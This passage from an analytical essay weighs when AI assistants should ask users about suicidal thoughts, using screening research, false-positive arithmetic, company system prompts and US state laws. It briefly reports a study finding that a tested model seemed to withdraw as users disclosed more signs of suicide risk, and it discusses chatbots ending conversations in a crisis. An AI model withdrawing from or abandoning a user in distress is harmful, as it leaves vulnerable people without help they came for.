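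People can also conceal only part of their risk. One woman in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around childbirth, told her therapist about the thoughts but not that she was about to act on them. Someone may reveal only what seems safe, so even a person who answers "yes" can leave out the most urgent part.

### Whether people tell a machine more

If people hide suicidal thoughts because of how others might react, they may be more honest with a machine. Researchers have tested computer interviews with suicidal patients since the 1970s. In *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, Levine, Ancil and Roberts had a computer and then a psychiatrist interview 102 patients admitted to hospital after self-harm. The computer predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did. Patients may have told the computer more, but it may also have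 done better because it asked everyone the same questions, while the patient's personality may have influenced the psychiatrist's judgment.

In one study in Obegi's review, nearly 60% of the people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Obegi blames the way clinicians ask and respond. That probably explains part of the difference, but suicidal thoughts can also fade within a day, and in any group selected for saying yes, some will later say no.

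Unlike an app with a rating scale, however, a chatbot replies. Recent surveys suggest that most people would still rather talk to a person. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 1,805 US adults viewed human professionals more favourably than AI tools, though 13% said they usually turned to no one. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help for suicidal thoughts. They were less inclined to go to a chatbot than to friends, family or professionals, but more anxious participants were more willing to use one.

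In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for support. Most were already in clinical care, and the reason they gave most often for using one was that they didn't want to burden other people. A user who writes "everyone would be better off without me" may likewise be unwilling to trouble a friend but willing to tell a chatbot. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 63% of the young Americans who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody that they did.

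These surveys cover where people choose to take their troubles. None of them randomly assigned people to hear the same question from a chatbot or from a person, so they can't show which would get more truthful answers. They show even less about how truthfully someone would answer if they had only wanted help with an email.

Any advantage a machine has may also depend on what users think will happen to their words. According to *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), many users believe that laws such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protect their chatbot conversations, which is mostly untrue. Some users may be candid because of this mistake, and could become less so once they learn that companies store conversations and that staff may read some of them. A teenager whose account can send alerts to a parent already has a reason to deny suicidal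 thoughts. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with more serious problems were less keen for the AI to escalate a crisis, so the users in most danger may have the strongest motive to deny it.

The assistant's behaviour also matters. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), by a team that included practising therapists, found that the model tested seemed to withdraw as users disclosed more signs of risk. Newer models may do better, but someone who has had that reaction from an assistant once has less reason to answer honestly the next time.

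### The probability that remains

A rough calculation shows how much a "no" should reassure. Suppose that, among users who write something like our example message, 20% are having suicidal thoughts. Suppose too that the assistant's question has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. Of 1,000 such users:

- 200 are having suicidal thoughts, of whom 140 say yes and 60 say no.
- 800 are not, of whom 40 say yes and 760 say no.

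Of the 820 people who say no, 60 are having suicidal thoughts. A no therefore lowers the probability that someone is having suicidal thoughts from 20% to about 7% (60 / 820). That is still higher than the 5.3% of American adults who report serious thoughts of suicide at any time in a year.

The 70% sensitivity is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The ASQ's 97% is probably too high for an assistant. Obegi found that about half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them, which would put sensitivity near 50%.

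| Sensitivity of the question | Probability after a "no" | Probability after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 70% | 7.3% | 78% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 71% |

Asking again straight away may not help much, because someone who said no for fear of hospital will probably say no again. If the second answer were independent of the first, another "no" would bring the 7% down to about 2.4%, but if everyone repeated their first answer, the figure would stay at 7% however many times the assistant asked.

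Repeating the question also has drawbacks, even though frequent questions have not made suicidal thoughts worse on average in studies. A user who has just said no may take a second question as disbelief. The patients in Washington wanted people to listen and show they cared without overreacting, and a user who feels interrogated may stop making the kind of remark that prompted the question.

The assistant can accept a "no" and still act on the rest of the message. Berman examined the records of 157 patients who died by suicide in *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*. Some had denied suicidal thoughts when last asked. Most had records of anxiety or agitation and of trouble sleeping in their final month. Those problems are too common to predict a suicide, but they deserve help whatever the person says about suicide. Our user has not slept properly since March. The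 assistant can write the email, take the lost sleep seriously, and mention where to find support even if the user has said no.

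## False positives and the threshold for asking

If the sleepless user was only venting, the assistant didn't need to ask about suicide, but asking once does little harm. An assistant that asks readily, though, will ask many people who were never suicidal, so its developers have to decide how many needless questions they will accept for each suicidal person it reaches.

### Two kinds of mistake

A test can flag someone who has no suicidal thoughts, such as a novelist whose character wants to die. It can also flag someone who has suicidal thoughts but would never have acted on them. Critics of screening often count both as false positives. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, for example, cites research in which 95% of the patients whom clinicians judged high-risk never died by suicide. Many of those patients were presumably still desperate. If an assistant asks only to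 find out whether someone is having suicidal thoughts, a truthful yes from such a person is a correct result. It becomes a false positive when someone uses it to predict whether the person will act, for example to decide whether to send the police.

A truthful yes can also refer to a suicide attempt made years ago. In *Implementing Suicide Risk Screening in a Virtual Addiction Clinic*, 14 of the 19 patients who tested positive on the ASQ reported no recent suicidal thoughts, only an attempt between 2 and 38 years earlier.

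People who turn out not to be suicidal may still need help. *Important Variables When Screening for Students at Suicidal Risk* reports on the French schools in the SEYLE trial, where questionnaires identified 71.5% of pupils in the screening programme as at risk and clinicians referred 16.2% for care after an interview. That gap probably overstates the number of false positives, because across the whole trial, fewer than half of the invited pupils attended an interview. The paper also cites research showing that people wrongly flagged by psychiatric screening coped worse than the general population and used mental health services more.

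*Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department* reports a similar finding. Staff followed a positive ASQ with the Columbia questions, and rated patients "low risk" if the second questionnaire found little or nothing. Of the low-risk patients who came back to the department within six months, 9.6% had a visit for a suicide attempt, compared with 1.5% of those who had tested negative on the ASQ. A kind question can therefore be useful even when someone seems to be a false positive.

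### What false positives cost clinics

The US Department of Veterans Affairs screens in stages to limit the workload. Patients who report any thoughts of death or self-harm on item 9 of the PHQ-9 then answer the Columbia questions, and those who test positive again are supposed to get a full evaluation. *Assessment of Rates of Suicide Risk Screening* (Bahraini, Brenner and colleagues, 2020) counted the outpatients who reached each stage in the programme's first year.

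| Stage | Veterans |
|---|---|
| Answered item 9 | 4,101,685 |
| Tested positive on item 9 | 142,632 (3.5%) |
| Went on to answer the Columbia questions | 97,226 |
| Tested positive on the Columbia questions | 17,000 (0.4% of all those screened) |

The department's records contained its standard full evaluation for 8,715 of these outpatients. Clinicians judged half to be at low immediate risk and 8.5% at high immediate risk. Not all of the 80,226 people who tested negative at the second stage were false positives at the first, because a person can report suicidal thoughts and still fall below the Columbia threshold.

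Asking the screening questions takes much less time than following up on a positive result. Orlins, Winner and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing Suicide Risk Screening*, put the questions at about 30 seconds and the follow-up assessment at 10 to 15 minutes. For 1,000 patients, the questions would take about eight hours. The assessments would add six to nine hours if 3.5% tested positive, as among the veterans, or 27 to 40 hours if 16% did, as in the children's emergency department.

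Orlins and colleagues interviewed 55 staff at children's clinics that did not yet screen everyone for suicide risk. One expected a regular visit to take 20 minutes longer if suicide came up, and another asked what good a positive answer would do if the patient then had to wait six months for a counsellor. The concern about time may be exaggerated, since most nurses and paediatricians who already screen everyone report little disruption. The concern about waiting lists is harder to dismiss because screening does not shorten them.

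False alarms can also send families to hospital. *Beliefs about and approaches to youth suicide risk screening and triage* recommends training doctors to do brief assessments themselves, partly to reduce unnecessary referrals to emergency departments. These visits can be expensive for families and take up scarce beds.

The most serious harm is a forced hospital stay, which may not even make patients safer. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom emergency doctors evaluated for involuntary hospitalization. Patients are assigned to doctors almost at random, and some doctors commit patients much more readily than others, so the researchers could compare these doctors' patients to estimate how hospitalization affected people whose cases were judgment calls. It raised their probability of dying by suicide or overdose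 within three months by 1.0 percentage points, from a base of 1.1%. It also reduced their employment and earnings and put more of them in homeless shelters.

These findings are preliminary and come from one county. The group included people reported as dangerous to others, and the result doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would have admitted. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*, a Swedish study, notes that most earlier studies found a higher suicide risk after involuntary care, but a few found a lower risk or no clear link. These comparisons are hard to interpret because hospitals commit the patients they are most worried about. The Pennsylvania design largely avoids that problem, so its result gives serious reason to doubt that forced admission is the safe choice in a borderline case.

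When the response is gentler, a clinic can accept a very high rate of false positives. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues modelled a health system that used a statistical prediction to choose patients for extra help. Everyone with a positive prediction got a $76 evaluation and was then offered one of two kinds of help. The researchers calculated how accurate the prediction had to be for the money to be well spent.

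| Help offered | Cost per patient | Assumed fall in attempts | PPV needed for a suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% |

A PPV of 0.8% means that 124 of every 125 people who got the calls would not have attempted suicide. The calls would still be worth paying for if the limit is $150,000 per year of healthy life gained. The therapy prevents about three times as many attempts per patient but costs eleven times as much, so the prediction must be more accurate for the therapy to be worth paying for.

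These thresholds are probably too low. The 17% comes from a 2015 review of nine trials. The adult trials that O'Connor's team pooled later suggest a fall nearer 6%, though those trials covered other treatments too. With a 6% fall, the required PPV for the calls would be roughly three times as high. The model also counts only the money and time spent on each false positive, not the distress or stigma. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* notes that staff who see too many false alarms may stop paying attention to them, which is also hard to price.

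### A million users

Suppose a million people use an assistant in a week and 1,500 of them are having suicidal thoughts. That share, 0.15%, matches OpenAI's estimate for users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The sensitivities and specificities in the table are assumptions.

| | Ask everyone | Classifier alone | Classifier, then the question |
|---|---|---|---|
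| Assumed sensitivity and specificity | 80% and 95% | 90% and 99% | As for each alone |
| True positives | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,080 |
| False positives | 49,925 | 9,985 | about 499 |
| PPV | 2.3% | 11.9% | 68% |
| Suicidal users missed | 300 | 150 | 420 |
| Users asked who have no suicidal thoughts | 998,500 | 0 | 9,985 |

If the assistant asks everyone, false positives far outnumber true positives. Only 5% of the 998,500 people without suicidal thoughts say yes, but that is still 49,925 people.

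Asking only after the classifier raises a flag increases the PPV to 68% but misses more people. The classifier misses 150 of the 1,500, and another 270 say no when asked, though the assistant can still show those 270 a helpline.

The PPV matters most if humans have to review the positives. At these rates, the classifier alone would flag about 10 million of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million users every week. If each case took a reviewer ten minutes, the company would need more than 42,000 full-time reviewers. If reviewers saw only the people who also said yes, it would need about 6,000.

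However, the example makes the classifier look better than it is, because the 0.15% counts only people who have given explicit signs. Suppose that 10,000 of the million users are having suicidal thoughts and only 1,500 show any sign of them. The classifier would still catch 1,350 of those 1,500, but it would flag only about 85 of the 8,500 who show no sign, and those only by chance. Its sensitivity for everyone with suicidal thoughts would be 14%, not 90%. The best argument for universal screening in an assistant is that asking everyone would find 8,000 of the 10,000, if they answered as truthfully as the example assumes.

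### When two tests make the same mistakes

The jump from 11.9% to 68% also assumes that people the classifier wrongly flags are no more likely than anyone else to wrongly say yes when asked about suicide, which is unlikely. The classifier will tend to flag people who write about misery and exhaustion, and they may also say yes when they mean that life is awful. The ASQ, for instance, gave false alarms for about a third of the psychiatric patients who were not suicidal.

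The next table shows what happens to the two-stage result as the errors overlap more. The number of true positives stays at 1,080 throughout.

| Share of wrongly flagged users who say yes | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no overlap beyond chance) | 499 | 68% |
| 15% | 1,498 | 42% |
| 33% | 3,295 | 25% |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 9,985 | 10% |

With complete overlap, using the question as a filter removes no false positives and loses the 270 suicidal users who say no. The ASQ figure suggests that 33% is possible, but that rate is probably too high for one question about present thoughts, because the ASQ also counts past attempts.

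Overlap is less of a problem among people who are suicidal. If the 150 users the classifier misses would have denied suicidal thoughts anyway, the two stages together miss 300 people instead of 420.

A second test therefore helps most when it adds information that the first one lacked. Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Suicide Risk Screening to Identify the Highest Risk Patients*, tested this with 2,744 patients at US military clinics. Of those who tested positive on item 9 of the PHQ-9, 4.1% showed suicidal behaviour within 30 days. This rose to between 7% and 8% among those who also did not reject the statement "I can't imagine anyone being able to withstand this kind of pain", and no additional cases were missed by adding the question. Most of the other depression questions on the PHQ-9 didn't help in this way. The result is based on only 13 people who showed suicidal behaviour,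 so it needs repeating.

The same reasoning applies to classifiers. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot that uses two models in sequence. The first flags anything that might be relevant, and the second, a slower language model, tries to filter out the false positives. The second model can correct obvious errors, but it works from the same text as the first. If a user writes "I'm done" about a tax return and nothing else in the conversation makes that clear, both models may get it wrong, whereas the user could clear it up in one reply.

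### The asking threshold

Whether to ask a particular user depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the user is having suicidal thoughts, B the expected benefit of asking someone who is, and C the cost of asking someone who isn't. If the assistant asks many users like this one, the average benefit is p × B and the average cost is (1 − p) × C. Asking is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C

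which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the asking threshold. If B is 50 times C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A developer who accepts that ratio is willing to ask up to 50 people needlessly to reach one who is suicidal.

The formula uses the probability before the assistant asks. The PPV of 2.3% from asking everyone is the probability after someone says yes, so comparing it with the 2% doesn't show that an assistant should ask everyone. The table gives the probability before asking for several groups, along with how many times larger than C the benefit B has to be.

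| Whom the assistant asks | Probability before asking | B must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Every user, if 1,500 in a million are suicidal | 0.15% | 666 times C |
| Every user, if 10,000 in a million are suicidal | 1% | 99 times C |
| Users whom the classifier flags | 11.9% | 7.4 times C |
| The sleepless user, at the 20% assumed earlier | 20% | 4 times C |

The case for asking the sleepless user is therefore much stronger than the case for asking everyone, and it holds even if the estimates are far off. If the chance that this user is suicidal were only 5%, asking would still be worthwhile as long as B was more than 19 times C.

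B is much smaller than the value of preventing a suicide, because most questions to suicidal people would not prevent one. Few of those people would have acted, and many drop out before they reach effective help. Suppose that getting a suicidal person to accept help is worth 200 times C on average. If half of suicidal users say yes when asked and half of those accept help, B is 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50 times C.

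B should also be measured against what the assistant would have done instead. If it would have shown a helpline anyway, B is only the extra benefit of asking, so the threshold is higher than if it would have done nothing. The temporary harm that the question does to some suicidal people should also be subtracted from B.

### Other actions need other thresholds

The same formula applies to any response an assistant might make to a possible risk, but B and C vary with the response. The ratios below are illustrative.

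| Action | Benefit to someone at risk | Cost to someone who isn't | B to C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Small | Tiny | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| Question | Moderate, if a good response follows | Small | 50 to 1 | 2% |
| Ending the chat | Probably negative | The user loses help with the task | None | No probability is high enough |
| Calling the police | Uncertain, and sometimes negative | Severe | 1 to 4 | 80% |

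A crisis-line banner does little for most people. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) notes that only a minority of people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide call it. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, users whose chatbots suggested professional or crisis support more often were no more likely to contact a professional afterward. Users whose chatbots suggested a friend or relative had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, although a survey can't show that the suggestion was the cause. A banner can still have a lower threshold than a question because users who don't need it can ignore it, whereas they are expected to answer a question.

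Ending the chat is different because it may harm the people it is meant to protect. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation in a crisis could amount to abandoning the user. If that is right, B is negative, and the more certain the assistant is that the user is suicidal, the worse it is to end the chat. An assistant can refuse a dangerous request and keep talking to the user.

For a call to the police, p has to be the probability of an imminent attempt, because officers can help only if the person is about to act. Someone who has suicidal thoughts but wouldn't act on them is now a false positive. Screening questions fall far short of 80% for predicting an imminent attempt. In Stockholm, only about one in 540 patients above the Columbia threshold died by suicide within a week. Attempts are more common than deaths, but their probability would still be far below 80%. Only something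 like a user's statement that an attempt is already under way could justify the call. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that refers self-harm cases to the police.

Connecting a user to a human without asking first is more intrusive than a question and less intrusive than a police call. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked six responses to someone who said they were thinking of killing themselves. An immediate connection to a human was the first choice of 21.8% and the last choice of 24.8%. Because opinion is so divided, offering the connection makes more sense than imposing it, since those who want it can accept and the rest avoid most of the burden.

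### What a needless question costs a user

Nobody appears to have measured C for an AI assistant, so estimates rely on indirect evidence. Recent user studies, including the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, have recruited people with mental health problems, who are the least likely to be asked needlessly. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. No published study seems to have examined how people who were not suicidal felt when an assistant raised suicide during an ordinary task, and AI companies don't appear to publish counts of complaints about it.

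The interruption itself takes little of each person's time. If a needless question takes ten seconds to read and answer, the 9,985 people in the two-stage example lose about 28 hours in total. Asking all million users would waste nearly 2,800 hours.

Feeling watched could matter more, but people don't seem to object to an assistant merely noticing distress. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey rated the importance of crisis detection at 4.16 out of 5, above emotional warmth. They disagreed more about what should happen next, and those at greatest risk were the least keen on escalation.

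Some of this reluctance comes from fear of the consequences. About a fifth of the participants turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody else to look after him during a hospital stay. To someone in that position, a question about suicide can sound like the first step towards forced hospitalization. An assistant could probably make the question less frightening if it could truthfully say that nobody will be sent to the person's home if they answer yes. Participants also rated honesty about the limits of privacy at 4.34 out of 5, so a false promise would be a poor way to reassure them.

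The downside of asking probably grows with each repetition. Staff in the clinics that Orlins and colleagues studied said that young patients get irritated when they are asked the same screening questions again. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81% of participants had received generic or repetitive responses from a chatbot, and 64% of those said that AI should not respond that way. People who had received more of these responses also reported worse outcomes after their conversations. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that asking the same stock question every week would annoy users more than asking one that refers to what they wrote.

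Needless referrals could also add to the workload of helplines, which Ajmani and colleagues say are often staffed by overworked volunteers. No one seems to have published measurements of how many helpline contacts AI assistants generate. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 900 million weekly users and 1% of those people contacted a helpline, helplines worldwide would receive about 90,000 extra contacts a week. The real number could be much lower because most people ignore helpline numbers, and people who don't need a helpline have little reason to call one. Some callers would be distressed but not suicidal, and helplines also serve them.

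The largest potential harm is that users learn to hide their distress. This harm doesn't show up in the conversation where the assistant asks. One staff member whom Orlins and colleagues interviewed was sure that some children say no to everything because they fear their parents will find out. Similarly, a user who regrets having written "everyone would be better off without me" may leave out such remarks next time, when they could be a real sign.

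A rough calculation shows that it could matter. If C is 1 and B is 50, the threshold is about 2%. If 30% of the people whom the assistant asks needlessly become guarded for good, and 20% of those later have suicidal thoughts that they would otherwise have hinted at, each needless question has a 6% chance of losing a later benefit of 50. That raises C from 1 to 4 and the threshold to about 7%. The 30% and 20% figures are guesses, and probably high ones. The users whom the classifier flags would still be above the threshold, at 11.9%, but a user whose remark was only faintly worrying might no longer be.

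## What companies and laws now tell assistants to do

Companies largely decide in advance when an assistant should ask users about suicidal thoughts, through training and written instructions. Anthropic publishes some of its instructions, and for much of the past year it has used them to tell Claude not to ask.

### The sentence in Claude's prompt

According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), Claude's website and mobile apps use a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the assistant receives before the user's first message. Under the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, Claude "should avoid asking safety assessment questions" when it suspects a mental health crisis, and can instead state its concerns and offer resources.

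The instruction is older than that. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) has the same sentence in a prompt dated 18 January 2026. Anthropic marks changes between versions and this passage is unmarked, so the sentence was already in the first version, from 24 November 2025. It was still there on 28 May 2026, in *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). These pages are Spanish and Russian versions of Anthropic's documentation, but the prompts on them are in English.

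Twelve days later Anthropic released a model whose prompt did not have the sentence. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) lacks the whole paragraph, including the advice to state concern, as does its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The sentence then returned in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), where only the first of three versions of the model's prompt lacks it.

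| Model | Date of prompt | Tells Claude to avoid safety assessment questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 and 18 January 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | No |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | No |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No |
| Opus 5 | 30 October and 9 November 2026 | Yes |

These prompts are for different models, so the table doesn't show Anthropic switching a single rule off and on. Only Opus 5's instructions on this point changed after release. The October version of its prompt also restored a warning against repeating people's feelings back to them in a way that makes the feelings worse. Anthropic doesn't explain why it left the sentence out or put it back.

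None of the prompts without the sentence tells Claude to ask about suicide; at most, they allow it. The Fable prompts also tell Claude not to make claims about anyone's mental state, which could make a model less likely to respond to a remark like the sleepless user's.

### What Claude may still do

Anthropic doesn't define "safety assessment questions". A clinician would probably take the phrase to mean a full risk assessment. On that reading, Claude could still ask the sleepless user, "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" But in the next sentence of the prompt, Anthropic recommends a statement that Claude can make "instead", so Claude could easily conclude that it should not ask about suicide at all. It would then tell the user that the remark worried it and offer a helpline.

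Most of these prompts also limit Claude to one question per response, so the six Columbia screening questions could take six exchanges. The Fable 5.1 prompt drops that limit. All three Opus 5 versions tell Claude to put a distressed person's wellbeing ahead of completing the task as asked. For the sleepless user, Claude might delay the email or add something the user didn't request.

Claude needs much weaker evidence to offer help than to suspect a crisis. When someone asks a purely factual question about suicide, all of the prompts tell Claude to end its answer by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support. Students and novelists will therefore get the same offer as people in danger. This resembles universal screening of everyone who brings up the subject, except that Claude offers help where a clinic would ask a question.

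Since April, the prompts have also told Claude not to make categorical claims about whether a helpline is confidential or might involve the authorities. This matters because fear of the police or a forced hospital stay is a common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts. Other chatbots have been less careful, and one reply that Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce describes crisis lines as "free, confidential, and available 24/7". Some people may not call if Claude can't reassure them about confidentiality, but a user who relied on that reassurance and then found a police officer at the door would have good reason to distrust the next offer of help.

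### What the prompts leave out

Claude's behavior depends on its training as well as its system prompt. In a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic says it rewards appropriate replies during training. It decides what is appropriate using people's feedback, its own ideas about Claude's character and advice from in-house experts. Its tests of longer conversations, which it runs without the system prompt, check whether Claude asks clarifying questions, among other things. Anthropic may therefore be training Claude to ask questions that the prompt then discourages. A model that has learned to avoid a question could also keep avoiding it after the sentence discouraging it is removed from the prompt. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how often Claude asks about suicide under any of these prompts.

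The published prompts don't cover every product either. They don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude with their own instructions. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Cowork, its app for office work. If someone asked Cowork to write the email to their manager, it would be following instructions that outsiders can't check.

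Claude refers users to human help, but they have to make contact themselves. The banner described in the first section takes them to services from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Anthropic also evaluates some people's risk outside the conversation. Its published protocol on suicide and self-harm says that when a concern reaches the company in another way, such as a user report, Anthropic draws on evidence-based methods to judge how specific and imminent the risk is. The protocol doesn't describe what the company might do next.

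### OpenAI's notes and chosen contacts

OpenAI's public guidance neither requires ChatGPT to ask users about suicide nor forbids it. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes training ChatGPT to acknowledge the feelings of someone who wants to hurt themselves and steer them towards help. ChatGPT directs people to the 988 line in the US, the Samaritans in the UK, and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. Staff could refer users to the police if they were about to harm somebody else, but OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, citing the privacy of ChatGPT conversations.

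In that post, OpenAI also said it was considering a way for ChatGPT to contact a person the user had nominated, which became Trusted Contact. It was also considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis. The network would be much closer to a warm handoff than a phone number is, and OpenAI said it would take time to get right.

The main change since then has been in detection. OpenAI now keeps notes, which it calls safety summaries, on earlier safety-relevant exchanges. These are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Mental health professionals helped decide when the system should write a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account, but the company hasn't said what those limits are.

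Such notes could help an assistant judge much better when to ask about suicidal thoughts unprompted. Suppose again that 20% of people who write something like the sleepless user's message are having suicidal thoughts, and that a note from an earlier conversation is three times as common among them as among the rest. For a user with such a note, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. Asking would then be worthwhile even if the benefit to a suicidal person were only 1.4 times the harm to someone who isn't suicidal.

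OpenAI says ChatGPT uses the notes differently, to calm a situation, withhold dangerous details or redirect the user to something safer. But the sleepless user hasn't asked for anything dangerous, so ChatGPT has no such details to withhold. OpenAI also mentions crisis resources and connecting people with someone they trust, but it doesn't say in either of these posts whether ChatGPT should ask about suicidal thoughts.

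### Google and the rest of the industry

Google's approach leaves the least room for asking users about suicidal thoughts. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison of company policies as of February 2026, Gemini treats self-harm as a kind of dangerous content. When the system rates a prompt as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, it redirects the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. A message rated below that threshold presumably gets an ordinary reply. Someone who makes an ambiguous remark might therefore get either the full crisis response or none, although asking what they meant could have shown which was right.

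The table combines that comparison with the later documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Policies at the other companies may have changed since February.

| Company | Detects | Offers | Asks about suicide | Hands over to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifier on Claude.ai | Concern and a helpline banner | Some prompts discourage it | By referral only |
| OpenAI | Automated monitoring, with notes across conversations | Empathy, grounding exercises and helplines | Not mentioned | Can notify a contact the user chose |
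| Google | Safety filter | Crisis resources | Not mentioned | By referral only |
| Meta (Llama models) | Classifier that developers can switch on | Depends on the developer | Not mentioned | Depends on the developer |
| xAI | No method described | Crisis resources, reportedly not always | Not mentioned | By referral only |
| DeepSeek | No method described | No policy described | Not mentioned | No policy described |

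"Not mentioned" is weak evidence about what these assistants do, because the comparison has no column for whether they ask about suicidal thoughts, and a model can ask a question that its maker never wrote into a policy. The comparison does show that the companies' public accounts mainly describe finding people at risk and referring them to help. Saltz and Leibowicz also found that companies rarely document clearly how they detect risk or judge whether their response succeeded. Outsiders therefore can't tell what confidence level Google's filter requires before it ends a conversation, or how many people who see Anthropic's banner use it.

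Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* sorts company responses into six common types. As of February 2026, the organization knew of no company that passed self-harm cases directly to human support instead of referring the user elsewhere. Trusted Contact is only a partial exception, since it notifies someone the user chose, who may not know what to do. The report lists direct handover among the unsolved problems, partly because some users would rather talk to the AI than to a person.

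### What California and New York require

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the best-known law on the subject. It applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts systems used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. ChatGPT and Claude are sold partly as tools for work, but people also confide in them, so the law probably covers them.

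California's SB 243 bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details online. Anthropic's protocol doesn't mention SB 243, but its title and some of its wording closely follow the statute. The duty falls on whoever makes the chatbot available to people in California, so a small company that builds a companion app on Claude needs its own protocol. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

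SB 243 does not require a chatbot to ask about suicide. The operator must refer a user to a crisis service when the user "expresses" suicidal ideation, but the law doesn't specify whether a hint is enough. If the sleepless user's remark counts, the operator must make the referral, but it doesn't have to ask what the user meant in either case.

New York's law on AI companions took effect earlier, in November 2025. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation that a user expresses, including referring the user to a crisis service once the system detects it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A company can comply with this law, too, by detecting suicidal ideation and making the referral, without asking the user any questions.

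Although the New York law is meant to protect suicidal users, it could even discourage assistants from volunteering questions about how they are coping. The law defines an AI companion as a system that does all three of the following: remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, keeps up a dialogue about personal matters, and asks emotional questions that the user did not prompt. An assistant that remembers its users and talks about their lives already has two of these features, so if it also starts asking how they are coping, it comes closer to meeting the definition and taking on the legal duties that go with it. The effect is probably small, because the law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, and a question about something the user has just said is arguably prompted.

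Other states, including Washington and Oregon, took up companion chatbot bills in 2026 that also centred on protocols for suicidal ideation. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules that would require a human to take over a conversation about suicide and inform a guardian or emergency contact. A company could not follow both this proposal and OpenAI's reasoning about privacy, because they require opposite responses to the same message. Partnership on AI warns that legal mandates may contradict each other or lack supporting evidence.

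### The duty to measure suicidal ideation

One provision of SB 243 could lead companies to ask users about suicidal thoughts. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The same section requires them to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but it does not define those methods or require operators to report the resulting figure.

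The number of referrals is a poor measure. One person can receive many, and a company that shows its banner more readily will report more referrals even if it doesn't have more suicidal users. Companies may also differ on whether to count banners shown to novelists or to people worried about a friend.

A classifier could meet the requirement if clinicians read a sample of conversations and checked its decisions, but it would miss users who didn't mention their suicidal thoughts. Nearly all the established instruments, including the ASQ, the Columbia scale and item 9 of the PHQ-9, work by asking people questions. A company would have to ask at least some of its users to learn how many were having suicidal thoughts.

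It would also have to correct the answers. Take the earlier example in which 10,000 of a million users are having suicidal thoughts, and a question has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. About 8,000 suicidal users say yes, but so do 49,500 of the others. The raw result is 5.75%, nearly six times the true figure of 1%. A standard correction recovers the true share:

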